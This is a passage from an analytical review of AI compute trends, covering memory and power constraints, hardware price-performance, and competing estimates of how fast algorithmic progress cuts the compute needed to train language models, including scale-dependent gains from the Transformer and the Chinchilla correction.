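If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share of new chips needed for the largest run will double each year, which can't continue for many years. Training for longer won't help much. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027.

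### Memory

Data on AI chips also show memory lagging behind arithmetic. In an analysis republished by ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier, chip speed doubles every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) doubles only every 4.1 years. These results match those of Hobbhahn and colleagues.

In 2023 Asterisk described one scenario in which this gap alone limited AI progress. Training computation could grow no more than threefold by 2030 without long waits for data, and a model like GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Asterisk had also listed ways around the gap, including software that fetches data less often and high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory in layers and connects it to the chip through many parallel channels. Manufacturers have since shipped a great deal of this memory, and Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth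 shipped with AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

That bandwidth is expensive. Asterisk priced the most advanced stacked memory at $120 per gigabyte in 2023, against about $3 for ordinary memory. Backlist's *HBM is becoming the dominant cost in frontier AI chips* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. The processors, where Moore's Law applies most directly, were not a bottleneck.

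In December 2025 an executive at the memory maker Micron called the gap between memory demand and supply the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry. According to Epoch AI, demand from AI companies had by then also raised memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles. The shortage seems to have lasted into 2026, since Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), an investment firm's analysis, gives the memory maker SK Hynix an operating margin of 76% that August.

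If expensive memory raised chip prices in 2026, the 49% price-performance figure doesn't reflect it, because Epoch AI's series ends in 2025. The series also uses a single price for every chip except the H100, which it lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

FLOP-based figures can also understate progress. Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs finished models accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. New chips have improved at running agents much more than their arithmetic speed suggests.

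### Power and money

A single AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips do get more efficient. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, which is a gain of roughly 32% a year. (In the same overview, Epoch AI gives both 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years for leading chips, but 40% a year would mean a doubling in about two. The two Nvidia chips fit the slower rate better.)

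Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same pace, so power use still rises roughly in proportion to spending on chips. The power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Based on trends up to 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need nine gigawatts. The largest data centres of late 2026 are approaching one gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about two years to build.

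A power shortage can leave chips unused, which limits how much computation extra spending can buy, though it doesn't make the chips worse value. Spending has limits too. A Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the analyst Dylan Patel put the cost of renting a gigawatt of computing capacity at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Once it does, they have to borrow, draw on reserves or raise money from investors to keep expanding at the same rate. If growth in training budgets slowed from 3.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year and chips kept improving as before, training computation would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold.

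## How quickly does the compute needed to train a given model fall?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. The yearly tripling assumed in the breakdown of effective compute is a common middle figure. It comes from a study of language models, which gave an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimates vary partly because data are limited and partly because the studies measure different things but call them all algorithmic progress.

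### Retraining newer designs to an old score

One way to measure the fall in training compute is to pick a test and the best score anyone had reached on it by some date, then train network designs from later years until each reaches that score. Plotting the FLOP each design used against the year it came out shows how quickly the compute needed to reach that score fell.

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure this way, from 15 popular open-source image classifiers. It means the required compute halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

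Every design faces the same test, which makes the result easy to interpret, but the result depends heavily on the target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. An old design can reach an easy target with a little extra computation, so newer methods seem to add little. If the target is hard, the old design might need an arbitrarily large amount, and newer methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. The task matters too. Hernandez and Brown also found that in English–French translation, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved about every six months.

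### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The other method uses published results at every level of performance, so nobody has to choose a target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to about 100 vision models, adding a term for how much more the same computation accomplishes each year. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well inside that interval.

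*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies the same approach to text. Its team, which included Erdil and Besiroglu, started from the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, E its floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The middle term is the error from the model's finite size, and the last is the error from having finite data.

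The team then assumed that better methods act like free growth in the model and its data. If Y is a model's publication date and Y₀ a reference year, the effective sizes are

N_eff = N · e^(m(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(n(Y − Y₀))

where m and n are the yearly rates of progress. Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, m + n. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (m + n) years.

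In the preferred fit of the final version, n is about 1.27 a year and m is close to zero, which gives a halving time of 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The published median, 6.1 months, comes from refitting the law 100 times to resampled data. The data are too weak to show how much of the progress came from needing less text and how much from needing fewer parameters, though the fit attributes almost all of it to text. Neither n nor m differs significantly from zero on its own, and when one comes out higher in a resample, the other comes out lower, so only their combined effect is stable. The fit also can't separate better algorithms from better training text.

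The evidence is published test results from 2012 to 2023. The team found about 400 models in some 200 papers and through its own tests, and 231 of them had enough information to use. All had scores on at least one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. The main analysis included at most three models from any one paper, so that a few large papers wouldn't dominate.

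The team also tried about 90 ways of fitting the law. For instance, some gave each text collection its own constants, and others let the exponents change over time. To compare them, the team left out one model at a time and checked how well the fit to the others predicted its result. The preferred fit explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

### Why the interval changed from 5–14 months to 2–22

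The main estimate is that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 2024 preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The final version, presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The later interval is wider, which seems odd because a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one.

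The headline intervals in the preprint and NeurIPS versions of *Algorithmic progress in language models* come from different calculations. The preprint's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, with a median of 8.4, comes from the preferred fit alone, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether that fit uses the right formula. The NeurIPS interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, with a median of 7.5, pools the results of different formulas.

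The preprint also had a pooled result, 7.8 months with a range of 1.5 to 17.6, based on only the ten fits that predicted best. For the final version, the team pooled across the different formulas to better represent the disagreement between them. The team also rechecked the data and corrected errors.

A footnote in the final version gives 95% intervals that can be compared directly with the earlier one. The interval is 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred fit, only slightly wider than before, and 0.9 to 24.6 months for the pooled result. Most of the apparent change therefore comes from making the pooled result the headline figure. Epoch AI's web summary of the study still gives the older interval.

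The upper end of the yearly range is very sensitive to small differences in the halving time. A halving every 22 months is a 1.5-fold fall each year, and a halving every two months is a 64-fold fall. The two-month figure is rounded up from 1.7 months, which would give a 133-fold fall. The team was sceptical of such fast rates, and the slow end of the interval is more useful.

Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. When the team counted every token a model saw in training, including repeats, the median halving time dropped to 3.0 months. Allowing for the smaller benefit of repeated text gave 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how the team treated papers that didn't report the number of repeats. Simple comparisons of models with nearly equal scores gave longer halving times: 11.7 months at one level of performance and 16.6 at another.

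### What eight months adds up to

If the compute needed halves every 7.5 months, it halves 14.4 times in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a 22,000-fold gain. This is the algorithmic part of the 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute mentioned earlier. But no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The team thinks this is partly because early researchers never trained very large models, so there were no huge training runs for later methods to shrink. It also warns that some methods save more compute at large scales than at small ones, and that it has no compelling evidence that a tiny model with every modern improvement would match a much larger one.

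The final version estimates that the switch to the transformer was worth a 9.6-fold increase in compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 23% of the whole gain, or nearly two years of average progress.

The study found little evidence that algorithmic progress is accelerating. The team compared the rate of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each of these dates, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The data are too noisy to rule out a modest speed-up.

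Language models seem to improve quickly by the standards of other software. The preprint cites a survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, and many others had stagnated. The preprint also describes an experiment with programs that solve logic problems. 2019 software on 1999-era computers solved about as many problems as early-2000s software on 2019 computers, so software and hardware had contributed about equally in that field.

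### How much of the improvement came from algorithms?

The team also divided the credit for better language models between algorithms and scale. Because what one factor adds depends on how much of the other is already there, the team used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. For an older and a newer model, it changed one factor at a time in the fitted formula from its old value to its new one, in every possible order, and averaged how much each factor lowered the predicted perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among.

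Suppose that more computation alone would cut perplexity from 100 to 50, better algorithms alone would cut it to 80, and both together would cut it to 40. If computation is counted first, it gets credit for 50 points and algorithms get the remaining 10. If algorithms are counted first, they get 20 and computation gets 40. Averaging the two orders gives computation 45 points and algorithms 15, so computation gets 75% of the credit.

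By this method, more computation and data account for 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models, and algorithms for 5% to 40%, depending on which models the team compared. In the final version, algorithms account for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, slightly above the headline range. They account for 24% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3, and 5% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2, which followed a year later. The team calls these figures illustrative because they ignore the uncertainty in the fit.

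Algorithms can improve quickly and still account for a small share of the gains, because their share also depends on how much budgets grow. In the year before GPT-2, there was time for the compute needed to halve only once or twice, while developers made models and training sets much larger. If budgets had stayed the same, algorithms would have accounted for all the gains, even at the same rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu did a similar calculation for vision and attributed 25% to 70% of the gains to algorithms, 30% to 55% to physical computation and 10% to 30% to data.

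### Estimates based on general ability

Those language-model results cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Leaving out post-training matters more now than it did in 2023. According to Epoch AI's research list, *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

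The sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues found includes some of the benefit of post-training, because they measured general ability. To fit their equation, C = k ln F + b, they estimated k within families of Llama models, because models in one family share methods and data and differ mainly in size. They used that k to calculate b, the quality of the methods, for other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by the average k of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives the sixfold figure.

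| Models used to estimate k | k | Fall per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The overall range of 1-fold to 50-fold runs from the lowest end of these intervals to the highest. When k is low, the calculation attributes less of the rise in ability to extra computation and more to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low k for Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. The estimates from the other two families are fourfold or fivefold.

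They also tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. By that measure, the compute needed fell about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, a lead author of both language-model studies, describes the weaknesses of such estimates. One of his papers had assumed that every company has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. At that rate, a tripling each year would become annual growth of only about 13%.

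Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though he admits that it might change from day to day. He derives a slower rate, 2-fold to 5-fold a year, from comparing GPT models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. Post-training might account for the difference, but there is little public data on how much compute it takes. Anthropic has informally estimated 3-fold a year for post-training, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by 3-fold for pre-training would give 9-fold a year.

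Ho also questions his own estimate that methods become ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, they should have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, but the two designs don't seem different enough for that. He suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better data and from methods that save more compute as training runs grow.

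*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes a lower figure from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2025 put the rate at "maybe ~4x/year". At that rate, the compute needed halves every six months. Amodei's figure is a guess, though he can see training runs that outside researchers can't.

### Catching up with a model and surpassing it

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has.

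He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he looked for the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models on a logarithmic scale and used its slope to calculate the yearly fall. The median across the scores was 16-fold a year, a halving about every three months. An average using weights he chose by judgement was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

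The rate varies enormously between individual lines. At a score of 50, the computation needed fell 2.1-fold a year, and at 45 it fell 30,000-fold a year. The 45-point line covers less than seven months, so its yearly rate is an extrapolation. Without that line, the weighted average would be about 25-fold instead of 57-fold, while the median would hardly change.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with one-eleventh of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed fell about 46-fold a year. But when reasoning, the newer model produced about seven times as much text on the index's tests as the older one. Scher estimated that running the tests cost $38 instead of $3.40, so higher running costs offset some of the savings in training.

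A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that a few wasteful models were driving the result, especially Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. These models had used huge amounts of compute, so later models that matched them looked very efficient. Scher repeated the analysis without them and again got a median of 16-fold, with a weighted average of 44-fold. The reader then withdrew that part of the objection.

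The reader's wider criticism is stronger. A method whose results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year can't give a precise rate. It also selects the model trained with the least compute at each score, so any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to be selected. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200-fold because of a couple of such errors, which he later corrected. Newer models have also had more training aimed at benchmarks like these, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. Scher doesn't rely on the 60-fold figure, and his overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

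Scher's and the reader's forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. Scher forecast that a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's release in September 2025, the least training compute needed to match its score would be about 20 times lower. The reader forecast about 13 times lower, and mainly doubted that the whole reduction should count as algorithmic progress.

Progress at the frontier, meaning how much the best models would improve with better methods if compute stayed the same, is harder to measure. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by imagining the methods of 2012 scaled up to match the models of 2018. Nobody ever did this, so researchers have to estimate the answer from smaller models.

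Catch-up can be much faster because developers can use a leading model to train others that match it. Suppose a developer trains the best model in the world with 10^25 FLOP. Another developer can train a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation, and might reach the same ability with 10^24 FLOP. Catch-up progress is then tenfold. The first developer can't use distillation to get ahead, because there is no better model to copy. The FLOP count for the smaller model also usually leaves out the computation that went into the larger one.

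Even without distillation, later developers know that the ability is possible, and they may know how the leader achieved it. Competition to be first can also lead the leader to use more compute than necessary. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and appears on the same 45-point line with far less computation, but as Scher notes, the field did not become ten times as efficient in that week.

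| Source | What it covers | Method | Fall per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 100 vision models | Scaling law with a time term | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time term | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
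| Ho and colleagues | General ability of leading models | Return to computation from Llama models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Amodei | Progress as of 2025 | Guess | 4× | – |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, including post-training | Judgement from several studies | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each score | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around 20×) |

Which figure to multiply by the hardware gain depends on what is being forecast. A catch-up rate can help estimate how soon a smaller company could afford to train a model as good as today's best. It would overstate the progress of the best models themselves, because much of the catch-up depends on those models already existing.

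Even slow algorithmic progress, combined with hardware gains, is enough to outpace Moore's Law. If computing power per dollar grows by 32% a year, near the low end of the hardware estimates, algorithmic efficiency has to grow by only about 7% a year for the product of the two to exceed a doubling every two years. Every central estimate in the table is far above 7%, and so is the low end of every interval except the one from Ho and colleagues, which includes zero progress.

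The share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms depends much more on the exact rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, algorithms accounted for 40% of the growth. Their share would be about 20% if efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year and 58% if it rose tenfold.

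## Do algorithmic gains depend on the growth of compute?

Anyone who multiplies a hardware gain by a yearly rate of algorithmic progress assumes that a better method cuts the computation needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues had to assume this, but researchers at MIT have tested it on small language models. Their results suggest that the two most important changes in language models since 2012 cut computation by a larger factor in larger training runs. If so, some of what earlier studies recorded as algorithmic progress came from developers training bigger models.

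### Two scaling curves with different slopes

If you plot a method's loss above the floor against training computation, with both axes logarithmic, the points fall roughly on a straight line. A better method has a lower line. If the two lines are parallel, the better method reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every scale. If its line is steeper, that factor grows with scale.

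Suppose the old method's loss follows L − L∞ = A₁C^(−α₁) and the new method's follows L − L∞ = A₂C^(−α₂). When the new method uses computation C, its efficiency gain is the computation the old method would need for the same loss, divided by C:

gain(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) · C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If α₂ is larger, the gain grows with compute, so it is scale-dependent.

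In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson gives an example with hypothetical numbers. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, while dense models use all of them. In the example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. By the formula, the gain grows by 29% with each tenfold increase in computation, reaching about 1.8 at 10^22 FLOP and 3.1 at 10^24. The measured gain can therefore rise from 1.1 to 4 without any new invention. A small difference in slopes is enough to produce this rise. If the dense model's exponent were 0.050, the mixture of experts would need an exponent of only 0.0556.

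Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had earlier sorted innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, partly by noting which appeared only in the largest models. The MIT team measured how the gains from innovations change with compute.

### The MIT experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the sources of the 22,000-fold gain estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. (Neil Thompson worked on both studies.) They began with ablations, putting one old component back into a modern model and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

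Most of the innovations produced small gains. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of marking each token's position 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. Different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments changed the result by less than 5%.

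Multiplying the gains from individual components overstates their combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once, the separate gains implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but their fitted curves showed only a 1.33-fold loss. They suggest that an old component does worse among modern ones than it did in its own time. The size of the overstatement is uncertain, because individual training runs showed a 2.7-fold loss.

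The tests also covered the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer. At a loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. For changes they couldn't easily test, the team took estimates from other papers: 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers, which split text into tokens. That brings the total to 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

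The team then trained LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web text. With the floor set at 1.9, the fits were:

| Design | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 · C^(−0.067) |
| 2017-style Transformer | 74.9 · C^(−0.089) |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 · C^(−0.093) |

The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, so the many refinements since 2017 barely changed how the design scales. The LSTM's slope is much shallower. With these fits, the formula for the gain implies that the 2017-style Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.328, or 2.1-fold for each tenfold increase in computation. The advantage is about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP, 14-fold at 10^16 and 29-fold at 10^17.

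The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided computation between parameters and text. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times the computation meant 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) implied 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. This change is called the Chinchilla correction, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the two published rules instead of running experiments. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, roughly the scale of the 2023 training runs in their analysis.

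### Extrapolating to the frontier

At that 2023 scale, the MIT team's estimates account for a gain of about 3,360-fold.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-independent innovations | 2.6× | 12% |

Gundlach and colleagues gave a figure of 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper, and still give it in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference. In both versions, they attribute close to 90% of the logarithmic gain to scale-dependent changes.

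The 3,360-fold gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the earlier study. Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap at 6.5-fold and suggest that data selection, tokenisers or many small innovations might account for it. The yearly rates are a better comparison than the totals, because the earlier team calculated its 22,000-fold gain over nine years, while the MIT figure covers 11. At 2.8-fold a year, the gain over 11 years would be more than 80,000-fold.

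The extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs of less than 10^17 FLOP to the 2023 scale. When the team varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% either way, keeping the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When it changed the slope without fixing the loss at any tested scale, the range was 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Developers have also spent years learning how to tune large Transformers and have hardly tried with large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. The team did check that a two-layer LSTM wasn't a stronger baseline than the one-layer version it used.

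Earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, but they also cite a 2022 study of machine translation in which the choice of design made little difference to how performance improved with more data. The Transformer's advantage probably grows with scale, but 352-fold is only a rough guess at how large it has become.

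At small scales, hardware may have improved more than algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress for training runs of 10^16 FLOP could be only 20-fold, while Moore's Law gives 32-fold over a decade. The 20-fold figure comes from their own scaling curves alone. With the estimates they took from other papers, their total was 76-fold even at 10^15 FLOP. If computing power per dollar grows by 30% to 50% a year, it rises between 18-fold and 86-fold in 11 years, so the two gains are of similar size at this scale. The usual finding that algorithms improve much faster than hardware applies to large training runs.

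### Progress with computation held constant

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the MIT paper's first version to estimate how much of the algorithmic gain depends on scale. As training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. If training computation had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM. Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the MIT paper, spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which makes it 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

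In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach compares this with the results of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024. Contestants try to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The training data stay the same, and in the main track the model can use only about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Any improvement therefore has to come from better methods.

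Gundlach finds that the FLOP needed fell about 30-fold, or 1.61-fold a year. Nearly all the savings in training time came from using fewer operations, while better use of the chips added about 1.1-fold over the whole contest. For the yearly rate, Gundlach counts seven years, from 2019 to 2026, because the starting model reproduces a 2019 design. Counting only the roughly two years in which the contestants made their gains would give about 5.5-fold a year. Seven years is the more sensible choice because some of the methods are older than the contest, but we can't tell from the contest how quickly the field found them.

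The 1.61-fold and 1.58-fold rates also agree less well than they seem to. For 2019 to 2023, the years both analyses cover, the MIT experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach thinks some speedrun tricks don't work on larger models or suit only this benchmark, and that the MIT experiments probably missed some innovations. The speedrun's gains don't depend strongly on scale, since they are about the same for a model with 1.5 billion parameters as for the small one, if anything slightly smaller.

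Other changes may depend more on scale than the MIT paper assumes. Forethought cites two studies of mixture of experts in which the advantage over dense models keeps growing with computation. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but both are well above the constant 2-fold gain in the MIT total. Some gains may shrink with scale. Forethought also cites a paper claiming that filtering the training text helps when computation is scarce but becomes counterproductive when there is enough of it.

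### Better data counted as better algorithms

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised heavily in February 2026, Steven Byrnes uses the MIT results to argue that the core methods have improved slowly. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to architectures, optimisers and the like have brought less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

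He says the finding that the computation needed halves every eight months is mostly an artefact of the method. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers had switched to it in 2018 and then only trained bigger models, the method would still have recorded a further 10-fold algorithmic gain, although nobody had improved the algorithms.

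Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's guess of fourfold a year counts some hardware gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication problems between the chips reduce its use of their capacity from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring that back to 60%, they might call it a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the extra chips have already been counted as extra computation. Shorter number formats can lead to the same double counting. Byrnes stresses that he has no experience of training language models, whereas Amodei has a great deal.

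As a check on his view, he breaks down a fall in cost. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this split:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they aren't measurements. But they show how a cost can halve every nine months, as this one did, while the learning algorithms themselves improve by only about 26% a year.

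In this breakdown, better data is the largest factor. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks the researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case that data is the main source of progress. Developers used to train on web pages with little selection. Now they process the text heavily, generate much of it with other models and aim it at the tasks they want their models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. A study that defines "algorithmic progress" as everything except computation counts the gains from better data as gains from better algorithms.

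Researchers can separate the effects of training methods and data by testing old and new methods on old and new text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared methods from GPT-2 to the recent open model OLMo-2, and datasets from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger 2025 collection with much more sophisticated filtering. They found that data mattered more, but call it naive to conclude that work on models was much less important.

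Gundlach also distinguishes the quality of data from the way developers use it. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens instead of about 100 billion. He matched the smallest GPT-2 with about a tenth of the tokens. But OpenAI had apparently trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while Karpathy used fresh text. Gundlach suspects that better text, with the amount held fixed, accounts for only a 2-fold to 4-fold gain. Adding a 10-fold data gain to the speedrun results raises his estimate from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold a year. He finds the data explanation more plausible for specialised tests, where developers can choose text that resembles the questions.

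Byrnes expects better data to improve scores on benchmarks and practical tasks, but not necessarily perplexity. The MIT team measured loss on a fixed collection of text and ran no experiments on data, so its results might not reflect much of this progress. The team also did not study post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning, which trains models on problems with checkable answers, probably works better at larger scales, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes. It says the evidence for this is only suggestive.

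Ho thinks both better data and scale dependence matter, and that almost all existing estimates are misleading because they mostly ignored them. But he doesn't think scale dependence explains everything. He doubts an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, since scale dependence might change with scale. The MIT results also imply a much slower rate than his own guess of 10-fold a year. And capabilities kept improving in the year before his essay though training computation grew little, which better data can explain more easily than gains that depend on bigger runs.

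### How developers measure the gain

Davidson asks whether AI systems that automate AI research could greatly speed up their own improvement without more chips. Many models of this process use a ratio, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They predict runaway progress if r is high enough. Davidson agrees that scale-dependent gains inflate the efficiency growth rate, because past gains came while training runs were growing. The amount of inflation depends on how a company measures its progress.

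He imagines a company that trains a leading model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. He guesses that companies usually do the following calculation:

1. Take the performance of the 2026 model.
2. Use the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms to find the computation they would need to match it, say 10^26 FLOP.
3. Divide by the computation the 2026 model used: 10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3.

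To estimate progress with computation held constant, the company should instead compare the algorithms at the 2025 scale:

1. Train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOP.
2. Use the 2025 scaling curve to find the computation the older algorithms would need to match this smaller model, say 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.
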